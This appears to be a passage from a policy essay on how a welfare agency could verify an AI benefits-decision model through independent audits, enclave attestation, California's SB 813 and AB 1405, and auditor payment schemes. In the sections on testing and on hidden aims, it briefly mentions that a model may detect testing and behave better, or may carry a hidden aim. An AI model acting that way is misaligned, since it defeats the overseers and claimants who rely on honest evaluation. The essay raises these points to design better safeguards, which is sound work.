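The agency could check the limits on the model's authority by itself, but it would need help checking the tests and the dissent. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a profession of private auditors with deep access to AI companies' confidential information. The auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security were true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice.

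They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes harm to other people from a system's unreliable performance, so a wrongful refusal of benefits would count. This makes the proposal broader than the state laws on frontier AI, which mostly concern catastrophes. The agency would still have to decide whether the error rate an auditor confirmed was acceptable.

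Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. A test of the model alone would not reveal that a manager had overruled the testers. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the ones the company preferred. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence the conclusions.

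Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by depth, using "AI Assurance Levels" from 1 to 4. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

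Auditors at levels 3 and 4 would take still less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform either kind of audit. For the benefits model, a level 1 auditor could probably confirm that the test reports contained the published figures. The agency would need an audit closer to level 2 to learn whether the company had left out a test or a dissenter, and even then a determined company might fool the auditor.

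The higher the level, the more access auditors need. Depending on the audit, they might examine the model's internal workings, training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to a few auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, it could let an AI system analyse the material and report the result.

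Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Clause 7 of the agency's draft does this.

The proposal's dozens of co-authors don't all endorse everything in it. Several work for organisations that assess AI systems, including Apollo Research and METR, which would have more work if governments adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look closely at how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't affect their point that outsiders can't check confidential records without seeing them.

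### Proving which model took the test

Even an auditor with the test logs may not know whether the company supplied the same model it tested. Secure hardware could settle this. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area designed to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside.

For the benefits model, the developer would send its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the agency would send several thousand encrypted past claims. The enclave would calculate a hash of each of the weights, the claims and the test program. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one number in the original changes. The enclave would then run the test and issue a certificate listing the hashes and the score, signed with a secret key held in the chip. Anyone could check the signature against information that the chip's manufacturer publishes.

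The agency would learn the score without seeing the weights, and the developer would never see the claimants' records. If the agency also ran the model in an enclave when deciding real claims, it could confirm each day that the fingerprint matched the one in Annex A. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of such a system, called Attestable Audits, and used it to run standard tests on one of Meta's Llama models.

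A genuine certificate can still mislead if the company runs the test many times and reports only its best score. Suppose the model wrongly refuses one valid claim in 500, twice the agency's limit, and each test uses a different set of 1,000 valid claims. The model has a 14 per cent chance of making no mistakes on a single test. If the company ran 20 tests, it would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect score, and could prove that the score was real. The agency can prevent this by choosing the claims itself, keeping them secret and allowing the enclave to unlock them only once.

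The certificate also can't show that the test was any good. If the agency's old files record a wrongful refusal as correct, a model that repeats the mistake will score well. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in actual use. The same weights can behave differently with new instructions or another source of tax records, so the fingerprint would have to cover those as well.

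The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key could forge a certificate for a test that never took place. An AI developer often has access to the machines it uses, so the test should run on a computer in a building that neither the developer nor the agency controls.

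### California's two audit laws

California has begun to regulate those who would do this checking. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which covers individual auditors and audit firms.

The text of SB 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must have the necessary expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. The state can suspend or remove one for misrepresenting something in an audit report. Each must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

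SB 813 doesn't oblige any developer to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The March 2025 version would instead have given civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A developer could then have bought legal protection from the auditor along with an opinion, and people whose claims the model wrongly refused might have had nobody to sue.

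The bill's official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes a public register of AI auditors that must open by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

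Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A study of how often the benefits model refuses valid claims would therefore fall outside the definition unless some state law required the controls under review. The welfare agency could still commission the study, but the auditor might not have to register.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bills because it feared California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. BSA has a point about cost, since a developer might have to pay for similar audits in several states, though SB 813 directs officials to accept audits done for similar rules where practicable.

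California also has some power as a customer. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that state agencies have gained access to Anthropic's Claude, and that California now requires AI suppliers seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias and civil rights violations. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for high-stakes uses. This may be the quickest route for a welfare agency, because the agency can put the draft's eight clauses into a contract without waiting for the register to open.

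### A promise to hire auditors by New Year's Eve

The federal government has relied on promises. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. Duball gives its name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

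The companies agreed to four layers of checking. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. The committee would hear from the auditors as well as from the managers responsible for the tests.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

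Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it little to examine. Still, the accord creates a public promise that journalists and investors can check, which is more than most developers had offered. Its named concerns are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems they shouldn't. An auditor could report favourably on all of these without looking at how a model treats benefit claimants.

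### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may want to please the developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm might assess controls it designed, or accept terms that exclude the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open.

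In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of money if it upset Enron. AI auditors may be even more dependent on each client, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor could struggle to replace one it lost.

The best evidence that a different system of payment can help comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

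Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new one, they were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants themselves polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the random assignment or the central fund achieved alone.

California has adopted only the milder remedies. SB 813 lets an assessed company pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but the auditor may still hope the company will hire it again. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client while they take part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed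 them in the previous 12 months.

Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that has overseen American companies' auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Desai likewise recommends independent quality review, and warns that small developers may not be able to afford expensive assessments.

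The welfare agency could copy much of the Gujarat system. It could draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, charge the developer a fixed fee, and have a second firm repeat a tenth of the tests. Repeating a test works well for checking wrongful refusals, as it did for pollution, because both firms can examine the same claims. Repeating tests would do little to uncover hidden aims, which neither firm could reliably detect.

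### What each camp would still object to

People who want to rely on the developer would get most of what they ask for, because the developer supplies the test results, the gaps and the dissent. They might object that this disclosure helps competitors and gives lawyers material for lawsuits. The agency could keep the annexes confidential, although claimants would then have to trust the agency and the auditor.

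The draft gives people who discount the developer's word several ways to check it, such as secret test claims, officers' rechecks and private interviews. They could still worry that the auditor may want another contract and that the agency saves money when the model refuses people. A claimants' organisation might have a better reason than either to look for mistakes, and the agency could give it access to the rechecked refusals with the names removed.

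A prosecutor would find the draft much easier to use than a claim that the model was "rigorously tested", because each clause has a named signer and a record to compare it with. But the draft doesn't create a penalty, so supporters of penalties would also want a warranty or a law that covered statements about fitness. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar demand after the White House accord. Duball quotes him as saying that the risks would fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

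Those who think no developer can yet vouch for a model's aims could accept clause 4, which makes no such claim. They would probably add that the attestation still leaves the model's aims unverified. The company could sign every clause truthfully and still supply a model with a hidden aim, so the agency has to limit what such a model could do before an officer noticed. The agency might reasonably accept that risk for routine claims of up to $800 a month, with one refusal in ten rechecked and 91 officers ready to take over.

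The company could not use the same draft for a model that decided every claim after the officers had gone, because clause 2 would be false when it signed.
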